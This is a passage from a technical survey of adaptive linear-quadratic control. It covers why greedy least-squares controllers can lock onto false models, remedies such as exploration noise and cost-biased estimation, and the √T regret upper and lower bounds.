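**The closed-loop matrix is invertible.** Suppose that Fx = 0 for some state x. The system then reaches zero in one step, and the total cost is x'Qx + u'Ru with u = K₀x. But the Riccati equation can be written as P₀ = Q + A₀'P₀F, so the total cost x'P₀x is also x'Qx. Therefore u'Ru = 0, and since R is positive definite, u = 0. Then A₀x = Fx − B₀u = 0, so x = 0 if A₀ is nonsingular. Since P₀ is invertible too, B = B₀, and equality of the closed loops then gives A = A₀.

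If A₀ is singular, some false models can also have both the right gain and the right closed loop, but these models are harmless. The continuous-time theorem does not require A₀ to be nonsingular.

Least squares also can't settle on a model with the right gain but the wrong parameters. For example, the model a = 0.895, b = 0.477 has the same optimal gain as the true system, −0.618. It predicts a closed-loop coefficient of 0.6, but the real one is 0.382, so least squares will revise the model, and the gain will usually change too. Polderman concludes that a greedy learner has to identify the true system to control it optimally.

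Greedy quadratic control can settle on a wrong model because an LQR learner calculates its target from its own model. A wrong model can give a wrong target, which the learner's gain then achieves. In pole placement, the designer instead chooses the closed-loop eigenvalues in advance. In the scalar case, the argument that minimum variance control tunes itself, which uses a target of zero, works equally well for any other fixed target. For systems with one input, Polderman's monograph shows that under mild conditions pole placement rules are the only feedback rules based on A and B for which G lies inside H.

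Van Schuppen proves that process noise doesn't remove the conflict. For systems with one input and noise that reaches all state variables, greedy LQR control finds the right gain only in exceptional cases. Van Schuppen also conjectures that self-tuning occurs exactly when one can compute the control objective from the closed-loop output. The minimum variance cost has this property because it depends only on the output, whereas the quadratic cost also depends on the input.

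### Whether least squares ends at a false model

Polderman's theorem describes where an estimator can stay. Polderman explicitly doesn't claim that any estimation scheme converges to G, except when the state is one-dimensional.

A learner choosing from a finite list of candidate models can settle on a false one and stay there. Suppose the list contains only the truth (1, 1) and the false model (0.770, 0.5), and the learner starts at x = 1 with the input u = 1. The truth predicts a next state of 2 and the false model predicts 1.27, so the false model fits better if the disturbance is below −0.365, which has a probability of 36 per cent when σ = 1. In that case the learner uses the gain −0.461 from then on, and both models make the same prediction at every step. The difference between their total squared errors therefore stays fixed, and the learner never switches.

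If the true model fits better after the first step, the learner uses the gain −0.618. At this gain the two models predict slightly different states, so evidence for the true model builds up slowly. A run of unlucky disturbances can still make the false model fit better, and it then stays ahead permanently. The probability of this reversal is roughly the ratio of the false model's likelihood to the true model's after the first step. Including reversals, the learner ends with the false model in about 70 per cent of runs.

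It is less clear whether the estimates can settle on a wrong model when the learner can choose any values of A and B. In *Stochastic linear–quadratic adaptive control*, Levanony and Caines prove that, for continuous-time systems, estimates of the least-squares type converge to a point of G for almost every true system, under conditions that include every estimated model and the limit being stabilisable. But the true model also belongs to G, so this alone doesn't show that the limit is wrong.

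A rough calculation suggests that the learner still gains information about b, but slowly. Near a false model in G, noise keeps shifting the estimated closed loop by an amount of order 1/√t, and the gain shifts with it. The squares of these shifts add up to a multiple of log t, as in the static model of Anderson and Taylor. For the model (0.770, 0.5), they provide about 10 units of information on b after a million steps. The standard error of b is then about 0.3, while the error to be detected is 0.5. The estimate may therefore drift toward the truth eventually, but over any practical run the loss is close to that of a learner whose estimate never changes.

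### Noise that fades and gains that alternate

The most direct remedy is to add exploration noise to the input or occasionally interrupt the feedback, weakly or rarely enough not to raise the long-run average cost. Campi and Kumar (1998) describe this approach, which Chen and Guo developed from 1986 on, in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*. Levanony and Caines credit Duncan, Guo and Pasik-Duncan with a continuous-time version.

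If the learner in the unit example adds the fading noise of the previous section, with variance 1/(2√t), the standard error of b is about 0.03 after a million steps. By then the noise has added about 2,600 to the total loss, or 2.618 per unit of information. A learner that stayed at the model (0.770, 0.5) would lose about 91,000 over the same time. The extra loss per step from the noise tends to zero, but its total keeps growing.

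Noise is less suitable when the plant itself has none and the aim is to bring the state to zero, because it keeps pushing the state away again. Polderman's monograph therefore changes the gain instead. At step t the scalar controller plays

u(t) = (k̂ + (−1)ᵗ ε(t)) x(t),

where k̂ is the greedy gain and ε(t) is a small positive number, proportional to 1 − |â + b̂k̂|. If the estimates settle, the learner sees the closed loop at two different gains, on even steps and on odd steps. The difference between the two closed loops determines b, and either one then determines a, so no false model can confirm itself. The change to the input is proportional to the state and disappears with it. For small enough ε the state still goes to zero, and the cost can come as close to the optimum as the designer wishes. However, a smaller ε also makes the estimates converge more slowly.

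Polderman simulated the method with true values a = 1 and b = 2, an input penalty r = 100 and starting estimates of 6 and 9. Without the alternating term, the estimates after 100 steps were 4.08 and 10.00. They give a gain of about −0.385, more than four times the best gain of −0.090. Under that gain the wrong model predicts the same closed-loop behaviour as the true system, so further data do not correct it. The resulting cost was 16.7 times the square of the starting state, compared with an optimum of 5.52 times. With a constant factor of 0.2 in ε, the cost implied by the estimates fell to 7.03. A variant whose ε started larger and shrank with the prediction errors recovered a and b to two decimals. Polderman calls the cost of the excitation the price of adaptive LQ control.

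With process noise, the state never dies out, so a constant ε keeps adding regret. In the unit example with ε = 0.1, 10,000 steps give about 118 units of information and 308 units of regret, which is again 2.618 units of regret per unit of information. Two papers titled *Almost optimal adaptive LQ control* added a time-varying gain to the greedy law. Polderman, Boers and Arent (1995) did this for systems with an observed state, and Daams and Polderman (2002) did it for systems where the controller sees only inputs and outputs.

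### The cost-biased estimate

Another remedy leaves the input alone and changes the estimate. Since false models in G always have a higher cost than the truth, a learner can escape from them by preferring models with a low cost. Kumar and Becker introduced this idea for Markov chains in 1982, and Kumar applied it to linear systems with a finite list of candidates in 1983. Campi and Kumar extended it to a continuum of models. At every even time t, their learner chooses the model (A, B) that minimises

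sum over s ≤ t of |x(s) − A x(s−1) − B u(s−1)|² + μ(t) J(A, B),

where J(A, B) is the model's best average cost. It keeps the same model for the following odd step and always plays the greedy gain. The weight μ(t) has to grow without bound, but more slowly than log t.

With a finite list of models, as in the list of two above, a false model can beat the truth in squared error only by a bounded amount, so any weight that grows without bound eventually outweighs this advantage. With infinitely many models the argument fails, because the best-fitting model can beat the truth by an amount that keeps growing. Campi and Kumar call a direction of (x, u) space unexcited if the data supply only a finite total amount of information about it. They solve the problem by comparing the estimate with a model that agrees with least squares in the excited directions and with the truth in the unexcited ones.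 This model's squared error exceeds the minimum by only a bounded amount. For almost every true system, the model also converges to the truth, because least squares does so in the excited directions.

The rest of the proof runs as follows.

1. The comparison model's cost tends to the optimal cost J₀ of the real system. A model whose cost exceeds J₀ by a fixed margin loses to it once μ(t) is large enough. In the long run, therefore, the chosen models cost no more than J₀.

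2. The bias is too weak to hide a wrong closed loop. Up to time t, the chosen model's closed loop differs noticeably from the real one at no more than a constant times μ(t) steps. This is where the learner's habit of keeping each model for a second step helps. The state at that step contains a new disturbance, independent of the model, which exposes any discrepancy between the closed loops.

3. When the closed loops nearly agree, the gain's real cost is close to the cost the model predicts, which is at most about J₀. Only the optimal gain achieves J₀ on the real system, so the learner's gain must be close to it.

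4. At the exceptional steps the gain may be unstable. If each such step multiplies the state by at most c, all of them together multiply it by at most c raised to a multiple of μ(t). Since μ(t) grows more slowly than log t, this factor grows more slowly than any power of t, and the stable steps in between keep the state bounded on average.

5. The average cost therefore converges to J₀ with probability one.

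The method needs no added noise, but the designer has to know a bounded set of models that contains the true one, and every model in the set must satisfy a controllability and an observability condition. The learner must observe the full state, and the proof uses Gaussian noise. The estimate has no simple recursive update, because the cost term requires a Riccati solution for every candidate model. Levanony and Caines propose a related scheme that minimises the cost among models that nearly maximise the likelihood, which they call conceptual because it would require an instantaneous optimisation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) relax some of the conditions on the system in *Optimal Adaptive Control of Linear Stochastic Systems with Quadratic Cost Function*, assuming only that the true system is stabilisable and satisfies a similar condition on the state cost. They use a weighted least-squares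 estimate with random regularisation.

The bias can also take a very long time to correct the estimate. Suppose again that the list contains only (1, 1) and (0.770, 0.5), and that an early disturbance of −1.05 has given the false model an advantage of one unit of squared error. The costs of the two models differ by 0.091, so the learner returns to the true model when μ(t) exceeds about 11. This takes about 10⁵² steps with μ(t) = √(log t) and four steps with μ(t) = 10√(log t). The theorem covers both choices and does not show how to choose the constant. Campi and Kumar suspect that the weight could grow faster than their proof allows. Later algorithms that select optimistic models, such as those in *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2017), bias the estimate in the same direction and have guarantees for finite run lengths. The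 1998 theorem concerns only the long-run average cost, which converges to J₀ even if the total loss grows without bound, so long as it grows more slowly than t.

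## How much noise to add: the square-root balance, 2011 to 2020

Losses that grow like √T, T^(2/3) and T/log T all vanish when divided by T, so the average cost converges in each case, but after a million steps they come to 1,000, 10,000 and about 72,000. According to Mania and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári first stated the adaptive LQR problem in terms of regret in 2011. Their learner picked optimistic models, like the cost-biased learner of 1998, and its regret grew like √T up to logarithmic factors. However, it had to repeatedly solve a non-convex optimisation problem for which nobody had an efficient algorithm. Greedy control with fading exploration noise was the obvious alternative that needed less computation.

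Choosing how fast the noise should fade requires knowing how far off the estimate is likely to be after T steps, and how much that error worsens control. Ziemann and colleagues present such finite-sample results as a complement to the asymptotic theory, which they consider often very accurate in describing identification. Tsiamis and colleagues note that many of the tools came from learning theory and high-dimensional statistics.

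### An error bound that holds at every step

Lai and Wei's theorem gives the order of the least-squares error, but no constants and no step from which it applies. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that has explicit constants and holds at all steps simultaneously. Let S be the sum of w(t)z(t), where the noise w is scalar and sub-Gaussian with parameter σ given the past, and let V be the information matrix. Choose a positive definite matrix V₀ in advance, for example the identity. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

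S'(V₀ + V)⁻¹S ≤ 2σ² log( √(det(V₀ + V) / det V₀) / δ ).

The bound is called self-normalised because the same regressors enter S and V.

The proof is short. Take σ = 1, fix a vector v and consider M(v) = exp(v'S − v'Vv/2). Each new observation multiplies M(v) by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most one, which is just what sub-Gaussian noise means. The mean of M(v) is therefore at most one at any time, whatever rule selects the inputs. The vector that makes M(v) largest is V⁻¹S, but it depends on the data, so one can't fix it beforehand. The authors instead average M(v) over a normal distribution of v with covariance V₀⁻¹. The average still has a mean of at most one, and the integral works out to

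√(det V₀ / det(V₀ + V)) × exp( S'(V₀ + V)⁻¹S / 2 ).

A non-negative quantity with mean at most one exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and solving for the quadratic form gives the bound. The same argument works at the first step where the bound fails, because the mean is at most one there too. The probability that the bound ever fails is therefore at most δ.

In the unit example with exploration noise of standard deviation 0.1, the right-hand side after 10,000 steps is about 20 for δ = 0.05, so the estimate is within about 4.5 standard errors of the truth in every direction. The standard error of b is 0.1, so the guarantee for b is ±0.45. A textbook 95 per cent interval for one parameter at one fixed time extends two standard errors either side of the estimate. An earlier bound of the same type, which Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis published in 2010, gives more than 120 standard errors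 here.

The allowance grows only like √(log T), so the rate of learning depends on how fast V grows.

### Slow mixing does not slow learning

Successive states of a system resemble each other, so 10,000 of them might carry much less information than 10,000 independent observations. Statisticians usually account for this with the mixing time, the number of steps after which a process's state barely depends on where it started. For a scalar closed loop with coefficient f, the mixing time is of order 1/(1 − |f|). *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives a benchmark in which the squared error grows in proportion to the mixing time, so by this benchmark a system close to instability should be hard to learn.

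Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, showed that linear systems are easier to learn when they mix slowly. A slowly mixing system accumulates noise over many steps, so its states are large compared with the next disturbance, which makes the signal easier to detect. The errors after 10,000 steps for f = 0.382, 0.9 and 0.99 are as follows.

| Closed-loop coefficient | Benchmark based on mixing | Actual standard error |
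|---|---|---|
| 0.382 | 0.013 | 0.0092 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.0044 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0014 |

At f = 1 the process never mixes, and the error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. Above 1 it shrinks exponentially, like |f|^(−T).

Their theorem concerns x(t+1) = Fx(t) + w(t) without inputs, where all eigenvalues of F are at most one in absolute value. Under a fixed gain, F is the closed-loop matrix A + BK. Define

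Γ_k = I + FF' + … + F^(k−1)(F^(k−1))',

which measures how strongly k steps of noise excite the state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares error in F is at most a constant times

√( (n log(n/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)) / (T λmin(Γ_k)) ),

provided that the run contains enough blocks of length k. The proof does without a stationary distribution. Whatever the state is at some step, the noise of the next 2k steps adds at least σ²Γ_k/2 per step, on average, to the information matrix. Each stretch of the run is therefore informative by itself, and the learner need not wait until the system has forgotten the previous one. Some earlier analyses avoided dependent data by running the system many times from the start and keeping only the last transition of each run, which wastes most of the observations.

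The noise variance doesn't appear in the bound because larger noise enlarges the states in the same proportion. Since Γ_k is never smaller than the identity, the error in F shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. A greedy learner with a fixed gain therefore learns its closed loop without exploration noise. A good gain makes this slightly harder because it damps the states.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the model error

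The right amount of noise also depends on how much estimation errors raise the controller's average cost. Mania and colleagues proved that if the estimates of A and B are each off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the greedy controller's extra average cost is at most a constant times ε².

1. The Riccati solution P changes by at most a constant times ε.

2. The greedy input minimises u'Ru plus the predicted future cost of the next state. With the wrong model, the slope of this function at the correct input is of order ε instead of zero. Its curvature is at least the smallest eigenvalue of R, so the minimum moves by at most the slope divided by that eigenvalue. The gain error is therefore also of order ε.

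3. The extra cost of a stabilising gain K equals the trace of Σ(K − K₀)'(R + B'PB)(K − K₀), where K₀ is the optimal gain and Σ is the covariance of the state under K. This is the square-completion identity from the first section, averaged over the states. It has no linear term, since K₀ is the minimum, so a gain error of order ε costs order ε².

Suppose the true system is (1, 1) and the estimate has moved along the invisible line, so an error of d in b comes with an error of 0.618d in a.

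| Error in b | Greedy gain | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.639 | 0.0013 |
| 0.05 | −0.629 | 0.00037 |
| 0.01 | −0.620 | 0.000017 |

For small d, the extra cost is about 0.171d². Mania and colleagues proved the same quadratic rate for controllers that must estimate the state from noisy outputs.

No constant works for all systems. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, an error of 0.01 can give the estimate b = 0, for which no gain is stabilising. The constants in the theorems therefore depend on the system, and they are very conservative. In the unit example, the worst combination of errors in a and b raises the cost by about 3.7ε² when ε is small. Mania and colleagues' bound has a constant above one million. Simchowitz and Foster reduced it to 142‖P‖⁸, which is about 6,700 here, for ε below 1/(54‖P‖⁵), or 0.0017.

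Simchowitz and Foster also dropped the assumption of controllability, that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. Their method follows the straight line from the true model to the estimate and bounds the speed at which P changes along the way by 4ε‖P‖³. This means ‖P‖ grows no faster than the solution of the scalar equation z' = 4εz³. If 8ε‖P‖² is below one, that solution stays finite along the whole line, and so does P. In the unit example this holds for ε below 0.048.

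### From T^(2/3) to √T

Before the quadratic bound, designers had a guarantee that was only linear in ε. It came from robust control, which chooses a gain that works for every model within the error bounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), by Dean and colleagues, built an adaptive method on it. The learner updates its gain after epochs of doubling length and adds exploration noise with a variance of s² at the end of the run. The model error is then of order 1/(s√T). With a linear loss, the regret is of order

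T × 1/(s√T) + T s² = √T/s + T s².

The two terms are equal when s² = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). With a quadratic loss, the first term becomes T × 1/(s²T), and the regret is of order

1/s² + T s².

Now the balance lies at s² = T^(−1/2), where both terms equal √T. For a million steps, the rates are 10,000 and 1,000.

The same improvement appears if the learner explores at full strength for N steps and then commits to one gain. Exploration adds about N to the total loss, and the squared error afterwards is about 1/N. If the loss is linear in the error, the total added loss over T steps is about N + T/√N, which is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3). If the loss is quadratic, the total is about N + T/N, which is smallest at N = √T. For T = 10,000, the learner explores for 100 steps under the quadratic loss, compared with several hundred under the linear one. The learner must know T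 beforehand to choose N, but doesn't need to know it when using fading noise.

Robust control still has an advantage when the model is poor. In the unit example, the robust controller's guarantee covers errors up to 0.076, about 45 times the greedy controller's limit of 0.0017. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters at moderate uncertainty, and cite supporting simulations by Dean and colleagues.

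### The balance, step by step

The calculation above uses a single noise level for the whole run. To follow the regret over time, write the scalar system under u = kx + η as

x(t+1) = (a + bk) x(t) + b η(t) + w(t).

Least squares now estimates a + bk from the variation in x, and b from the variation in η, which is independent of x. The process noise keeps x varying, so the squared error of a + bk is of order 1/t. Only η gives information about b, so the squared error of b is σ² divided by the sum of the variances of η so far. If those variances shrink toward zero, the error of b falls more slowly than the error of a + bk.

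Let the exploration noise have variance 1/√t at step t, and set all other constants to one. Summed over T steps, the noise costs

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≈ 2√T.

The same sum is the information about b, so after t steps the squared error of b is about 1/(2√t). Since the loss per step is proportional to the squared error, the errors in b cost about

1/2 × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≈ √T.

At T = 10,000, the noise adds 200 to the regret and the estimation errors add 100. If ordinary operation excited every direction, no noise would be needed, the squared error would be 1/t, and the errors would add only about log T, or 9.

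For the unit example with its real constants, let the variance be c/√t. The noise costs 2.618 per unit of variance, and a squared error of d² in b costs 0.171d² per step. After T steps the total is about

5.24 c √T + 0.171 √T / c.

The best choice is c = 0.18, for which the noise and the errors in b each add about 95 over 10,000 steps. With c = 1, those two terms total 541 instead of 189. Errors in the closed loop add another 17 when c = 0.18. A learner that stays at the false model (0.770, 0.5) loses about 913 over the same time. The best c depends on the unknown system, so a designer can only guess it, but a wrong guess changes only the factor in front of √T, not the rate. These figures apply the quadratic formula from the first step, although the error in b is too large for it early in the run.

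### Noise that fades faster or more slowly

Suppose the variance at step t is t^(−α) with α between 0 and 1. The noise then adds T^(1−α)/(1 − α) to the regret, and the errors add (1 − α)T^α/α. Raising α lowers the first power of T and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest at α = 1/2, where both powers are 1/2. In the table, the first number in each cell is the regret from the noise and the second is the regret from the errors, with all constants set to 1.

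| Variance at step t | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 + 9 | 1,000,000 + 14 |
| t^(−1/3) | 696 + 43 | 15,000 + 200 |
| t^(−1/2) | 200 + 100 | 2,000 + 1,000 |
| t^(−2/3) | 65 + 232 | 300 + 5,000 |
| 1/t | 9 + about 1,250 | 14 + about 79,000 |

Constant noise identifies b quickly, but it keeps adding regret after the estimate is precise enough. Noise with variance 1/t adds little regret directly. But it provides only about log t units of information, the same order as the greedy gain's own fluctuations provide near a false model, and the resulting estimation errors cause almost as much regret as never learning b. The schedule t^(−2/3) does about as well as t^(−1/2) at 10,000 steps but clearly worse at a million.

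### Upper bounds for perturbed greedy control

Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, with the observation that noisy greedy control reaches √T regret. That paper perturbs the estimate instead of the input. At the end of each epoch, the learner adds a random matrix, with entries of size about t^(−1/4), to the least-squares estimate and uses the greedy gain for the result. Self-confirming models form a set of zero volume, so a randomly perturbed estimate almost surely falls outside it. The gain error is then about t^(−1/4), and its square, t^(−1/2), matches the noise variance in the balance above. The regret is at most of order √T log T.

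The paper also proves that the regret of any linear feedback policy is of the same order as the sum of the squared deviations from the optimal input, plus a term that depends on the final state. Earlier analyses summed the deviations without squaring them. For deviations of size t^(−1/4), the unsquared sum is of order T^(3/4), so obtaining the √T rate requires squaring them.

This guarantee is asymptotic, and individual runs can fluctuate a lot. In *Input Perturbations for Adaptive Control and Learning* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2018), the same authors add the noise to the input and prove a bound that holds with high probability at every step after a burn-in period. The variance of the noise is of order log²t/√t. For Gaussian process noise, the regret is at most

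a constant × √T log²(T/δ),

and the bound extends to noise with much heavier tails at the price of more logarithms. Here regret means the difference from the optimal controller's cost under the same disturbances, so the √T fluctuation of the cost itself cancels. The constant grows in proportion to C + 1/C, where C is the scale of the exploration noise, which is the trade-off between c and 1/c from the unit example. The authors simulated a system with three states and three inputs 100 times. The worst runs with input noise had clearly lower regret than the worst runs with randomised estimates.

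Simchowitz and Foster determined how the regret depends on the size of the system. With n states and m inputs, the closed loop has n² entries, whose squared errors shrink like 1/t each. The nm invisible directions depend on the exploration noise, and their squared errors shrink like 1/(s²t). Noise in m inputs costs about m s² per step. Over a stretch of T steps, the regret is therefore of order

n² log T + nm/s² + m s² T.

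The best variance for the exploration noise, s² = √(n/T), gives regret of order √(m²nT). For the pole on a cart, with n = 4 and m = 1, this is 2√T, or 200 after 10,000 steps if all other constants are one. The earlier bound of Mania and colleagues, √((n + m)³T), would give about 1,100. Simchowitz and Foster also proved a lower bound for fully unknown systems that matches √(m²nT), apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the system.

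Their algorithm starts with a stabilising gain that the designer must supply, and adds noise of variance one. It runs in epochs of doubling length. After each epoch, it computes a new estimate from that epoch and checks whether the confidence bound is small enough to guarantee that the greedy gain is safe. Once the check succeeds, the algorithm switches to greedy gains and reduces the noise variance as 1/√t from epoch to epoch. The repeated estimation keeps the n² term logarithmic. Without the doubling epochs, they obtain √((n + m)nmT), which is about 450 for the cart.

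The safety check uses the conservative constants of the perturbation bound. In the unit example, with an initial gain of −0.618, the check would succeed only after several billion steps, and until then the exploration noise would add 2.6 units of regret per step. The theorem is correct about the growth rate, but using the method in practice requires a less conservative check.

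## Why no method avoids the square root in general, 2020 to 2026

Exploration noise is crude because its variance follows a fixed schedule, regardless of what the learner has already found out. A learner that chose its inputs more cleverly might need much less noise. Until 2020, nobody had ruled out that such a learner could reduce the regret for a fully unknown system to a power of log T.

### Why logarithmic regret seemed possible

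By the regret identity, the excess cost of an input u over the best input is (r + b²p)(u − kx)². This loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive constant. In many online learning problems with strongly convex losses, the learner's squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, which adds up to about log T over T rounds. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret for known linear systems with strongly convex costs that change over time. Simchowitz and Foster report that Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured logarithmic regret for unknown systems.

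Other results pointed to √T. In 2013, Shamir studied a learner that picks a point in each round and sees only the loss at that point. Its regret grows like √T in the worst case, even when the loss is a strongly convex quadratic. An LQR learner has similarly limited feedback, because it observes only the state its own input led to. According to *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, researchers had come to believe that √T was the right rate for LQR as well.

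Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that square-root regret is unavoidable in general when A and B are unknown. With n states and m inputs, the best achievable worst-case regret over T steps is of order √(m²nT), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the system. Greedy control with fading noise achieves this rate, so no other method can improve on how its worst-case regret grows with T, n and m.

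### The worst case over nearby systems

Lower bounds on regret consider a set of systems and use the regret on the least favourable one, because a bound for a single system would be trivial. A controller that always plays u = −0.618x has no regret on the unit example, although it learns nothing. It does badly only if the true system is different.

Simchowitz and Foster consider all systems within a small distance of a chosen centre. The local minimax regret is the lowest worst-case expected regret that any policy can achieve over these systems. The policy may be random and may depend on the centre, the distance and the horizon.

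The distance shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) as the horizon T grows. Ignoring the constant, it is 0.1 for 10,000 steps and about 0.03 for a million. So even a learner that knows at the start that a and b both lie within about 0.03 of 1 can't avoid √T regret over a million steps.

The scale T^(−1/4) comes from balancing two losses. Suppose that b may be off by d, with a shifted so that the closed loop under the gain −0.618 stays the same. Reducing the standard error of b to d takes 1/d² units of information, which add about 2.618/d² to the regret. Ignoring the error instead adds 0.171d² per step, or 0.171d²T over the run. Learning b adds less regret than ignoring the error when d is large, and the two losses are equal when d is about 2T^(−1/4). For a million steps that is d = 0.063, and each loss is then about 670.

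### Two systems that need opposite inputs

Vignola and colleagues give a short proof of the √T rate that uses only two systems. The state has two components:

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t)/4 + θ u(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = u(t) + w₂(t)

In matrix form, A has the single entry 1/4 in its upper right corner, and B = (θ, 1). The cost of a step is x₁² + x₂² + ru², and the noise variance is one. The learner knows everything except the sign of θ, which is either Δ or −Δ, with

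Δ = ½ T^(−1/4).

For 10,000 steps, θ is 0.05 or −0.05.

The Riccati solution is diagonal with entries 1 and p, where p is about 1.06. The best input therefore minimises ru² + (x₂/4 + θu)² + pu², which gives

u = −θ x₂ / (4(r + θ² + p)).

An input disturbs x₂, which is undesirable, but a small input can cancel part of the x₂/4 that is about to enter x₁. The sign this input needs depends on the sign of θ, so the two systems need opposite inputs. For r = 0, the best input is about −0.235θx₂. The proof has four steps.

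**Near-optimal inputs give almost no information about the sign of θ.** The two systems predict values of x₁ that differ by 2Δu. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two data distributions differ, grows at each step by half the square of this gap, or 2Δ²u². For r = 0, inputs of the optimal size have a mean square of about Δ²/18, so the divergence over T steps is about Δ⁴T/9. Since Δ⁴T = 1/16, this is about 1/144 for every horizon. Someone who saw the entire run could guess the sign of θ correctly with a probability of at most about 53 per cent.

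**Larger inputs give more information, but they add regret.** If the expected regret were less than the bound below, the squared deviations from the optimal inputs would add up to only a small multiple of √T. Multiplying that sum by Δ² would give a small constant, so the probability of guessing the sign correctly would be at most 62.5 per cent.

**The input often has the wrong sign.** Process noise keeps x₂ moving, so |x₂| exceeds 0.4 with probability above 2/3 at each step after the first. Any input the learner then plays has the wrong sign for one of the two systems. Because the data barely distinguish the systems, the probability that |x₂| exceeds 0.4 and the input has the wrong sign, averaged over the two systems, is at least (2/3 − 1/4)/2, or about 0.21. When both happen, the input differs from the optimal one by at least 0.4k, where k is the size of the optimal gain, so the mean squared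 difference is at least k²/30.

**The squared misses add up to a multiple of √T.** The regret is at least 0.86(1 + r) times the sum of the squared misses, minus 2.4 for the boundary terms. Since k is proportional to Δ, k² is proportional to 1/√T, and T such terms add up to a multiple of √T. This contradicts the assumption that the regret was small.

For every r ≥ 0 and every horizon of at least 10,000 steps, the worst expected regret over all θ between −0.05 and 0.05 is therefore at least

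(3.6 × 10⁻⁴ / (1 + r)) √T − 2.4.

This lower bound on regret is positive only above about 4.4 × 10⁷ steps with r = 0, and only above 1.8 × 10⁸ with r = 1. With r = 0, it is only about 34 after ten billion steps. The theorem therefore establishes the rate, but its constant has no practical use. On these two systems, a learner that never applies an input has a regret of about √T/68, or 15 after a million steps, so the best achievable coefficient of √T for this pair lies between 0.00036 and about 0.015.

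The proof so far covers deterministic policies, and Yao's principle extends it to randomised ones. A randomised policy amounts to picking a deterministic one at random before the run. Every deterministic policy has at least the stated regret on average over the two signs, so a randomised policy does too. Its regret on the worse of the two systems is at least this average.

In 2020, *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* proved a regret lower bound of order σ²√T for a system with one state and one input. Vignola and colleagues adapted its proof, in which the learner knows a, and b is close to zero. If b is exactly zero, the best input is also zero, and the data contain no information about b. The 2020 construction needs an input penalty, because with r = 0 the best gain is −a/b, which grows without limit as b approaches zero. The two-component system works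 for r = 0 too, so removing the penalty is not enough to guarantee the logarithmic regret of the self-tuning regulators. Without the penalty, the best input in a single-state system cancels the predicted state completely. In the two-component system, one input acts on both state components, and the learner doesn't know in what proportion.

### Most systems have such neighbours

The two proofs above depend on systems whose optimal inputs are nearly zero, which is unusual. Simchowitz and Foster showed that when A and B are both unknown, the same difficulty arises around almost every system. The optimal gains of the indistinguishable systems (A − ΔK, B + Δ) differ from K, the optimal gain for (A, B). A formula by Abeille and Lazaric from 2018 gives the rate of change in the direction Δ:

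−(R + B'PB)⁻¹ Δ'P(A + BK).

In the unit example, the gain changes by −0.236 per unit of change in b. Minimum variance control of a single state avoids the square root because its closed loop A + BK is zero, so by the formula the gain doesn't change.

Two neighbours are enough for the √T rate but not for the right dependence on n and m, so Simchowitz and Foster use a large family of neighbours. They choose m directions in input space and l ≤ n directions in state space, and give Δ a coefficient of +ε or −ε for each pair of one input direction and one state direction. This gives 2^(lm) systems, or four for the pole on a cart with one input and l = 2.

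If a learner has low regret on every system in the family, its inputs must be close to the optimal ones for whichever system is real. A least-squares fit of the inputs to the states then recovers the gain, and with it most of the signs. But the data depend on a sign only through the deviations u − Kx, where K is the centre's optimal gain. To reveal most of the signs, the squares of these deviations must add up to at least m/(4ε²) on average over the family. The factor m appears because the learner has to deviate in every input direction. If the sum is smaller, the learner gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong, and the loss over the run is of order lmε²T. Choosing ε² of order 1/√(lT) makes both quantities of order m√(lT), so the regret is at least of this order in either case.

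The full bound, up to a universal constant, is

√(m²lT) × min(1, ν²) / ‖P‖²,

where ν is the l-th largest singular value of the closed-loop matrix, divided by the norm of R + B'PB. It holds for horizons beyond a threshold that depends on the system. If A is invertible and there are at most half as many inputs as states, one can take l = n/2, which gives the rate √(m²nT).

The upper and lower bounds agree in their dependence on T, n and m, but not in their constants. In the unit example, ν is 0.146 and the system-dependent factor in the lower bound is about 0.008. The corresponding factor in Simchowitz and Foster's upper bound for the noisy greedy algorithm is about 14, ignoring logarithms and universal constants.

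### Regret limits information

Ziemann and Sandberg (2021), in *On Uninformative Optimal Policies in Adaptive LQR with Unknown B-Matrix*, derive the square root from a relation between regret and Fisher information. They study systems where A is known and B is a known linear function of unknown parameters. For example, an engineer may know which nodes of a network are connected but not how strongly. With three nodes and two links, B has five unknown parameters instead of nine.

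An optimal policy is called uninformative if the optimal gain changes along some direction in parameter space and data collected under that policy contain no information about that direction. In a system with one state, one input and a known nonzero state coefficient a, the optimal policy is uninformative only if the input coefficient b is zero. If all entries of the input matrix B are unknown, the optimal policy can be uninformative only if the optimal gain K leaves some input direction unused.

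The paper's central principle is that a policy collects at most as much information as the optimal policy would, plus a constant times its own regret. If the optimal policy collects no information about a direction, a learner can find out about it only by incurring regret. Ziemann and Sandberg deduce that no policy can keep its worst-case regret near such a system below a fixed multiple of √T as the horizon T grows. That multiple depends on d, the number of independent directions of this kind that matter for the gain. The bound is of order √(d²T/n), which is again √(m²nT) for the largest possible value, d = mn.

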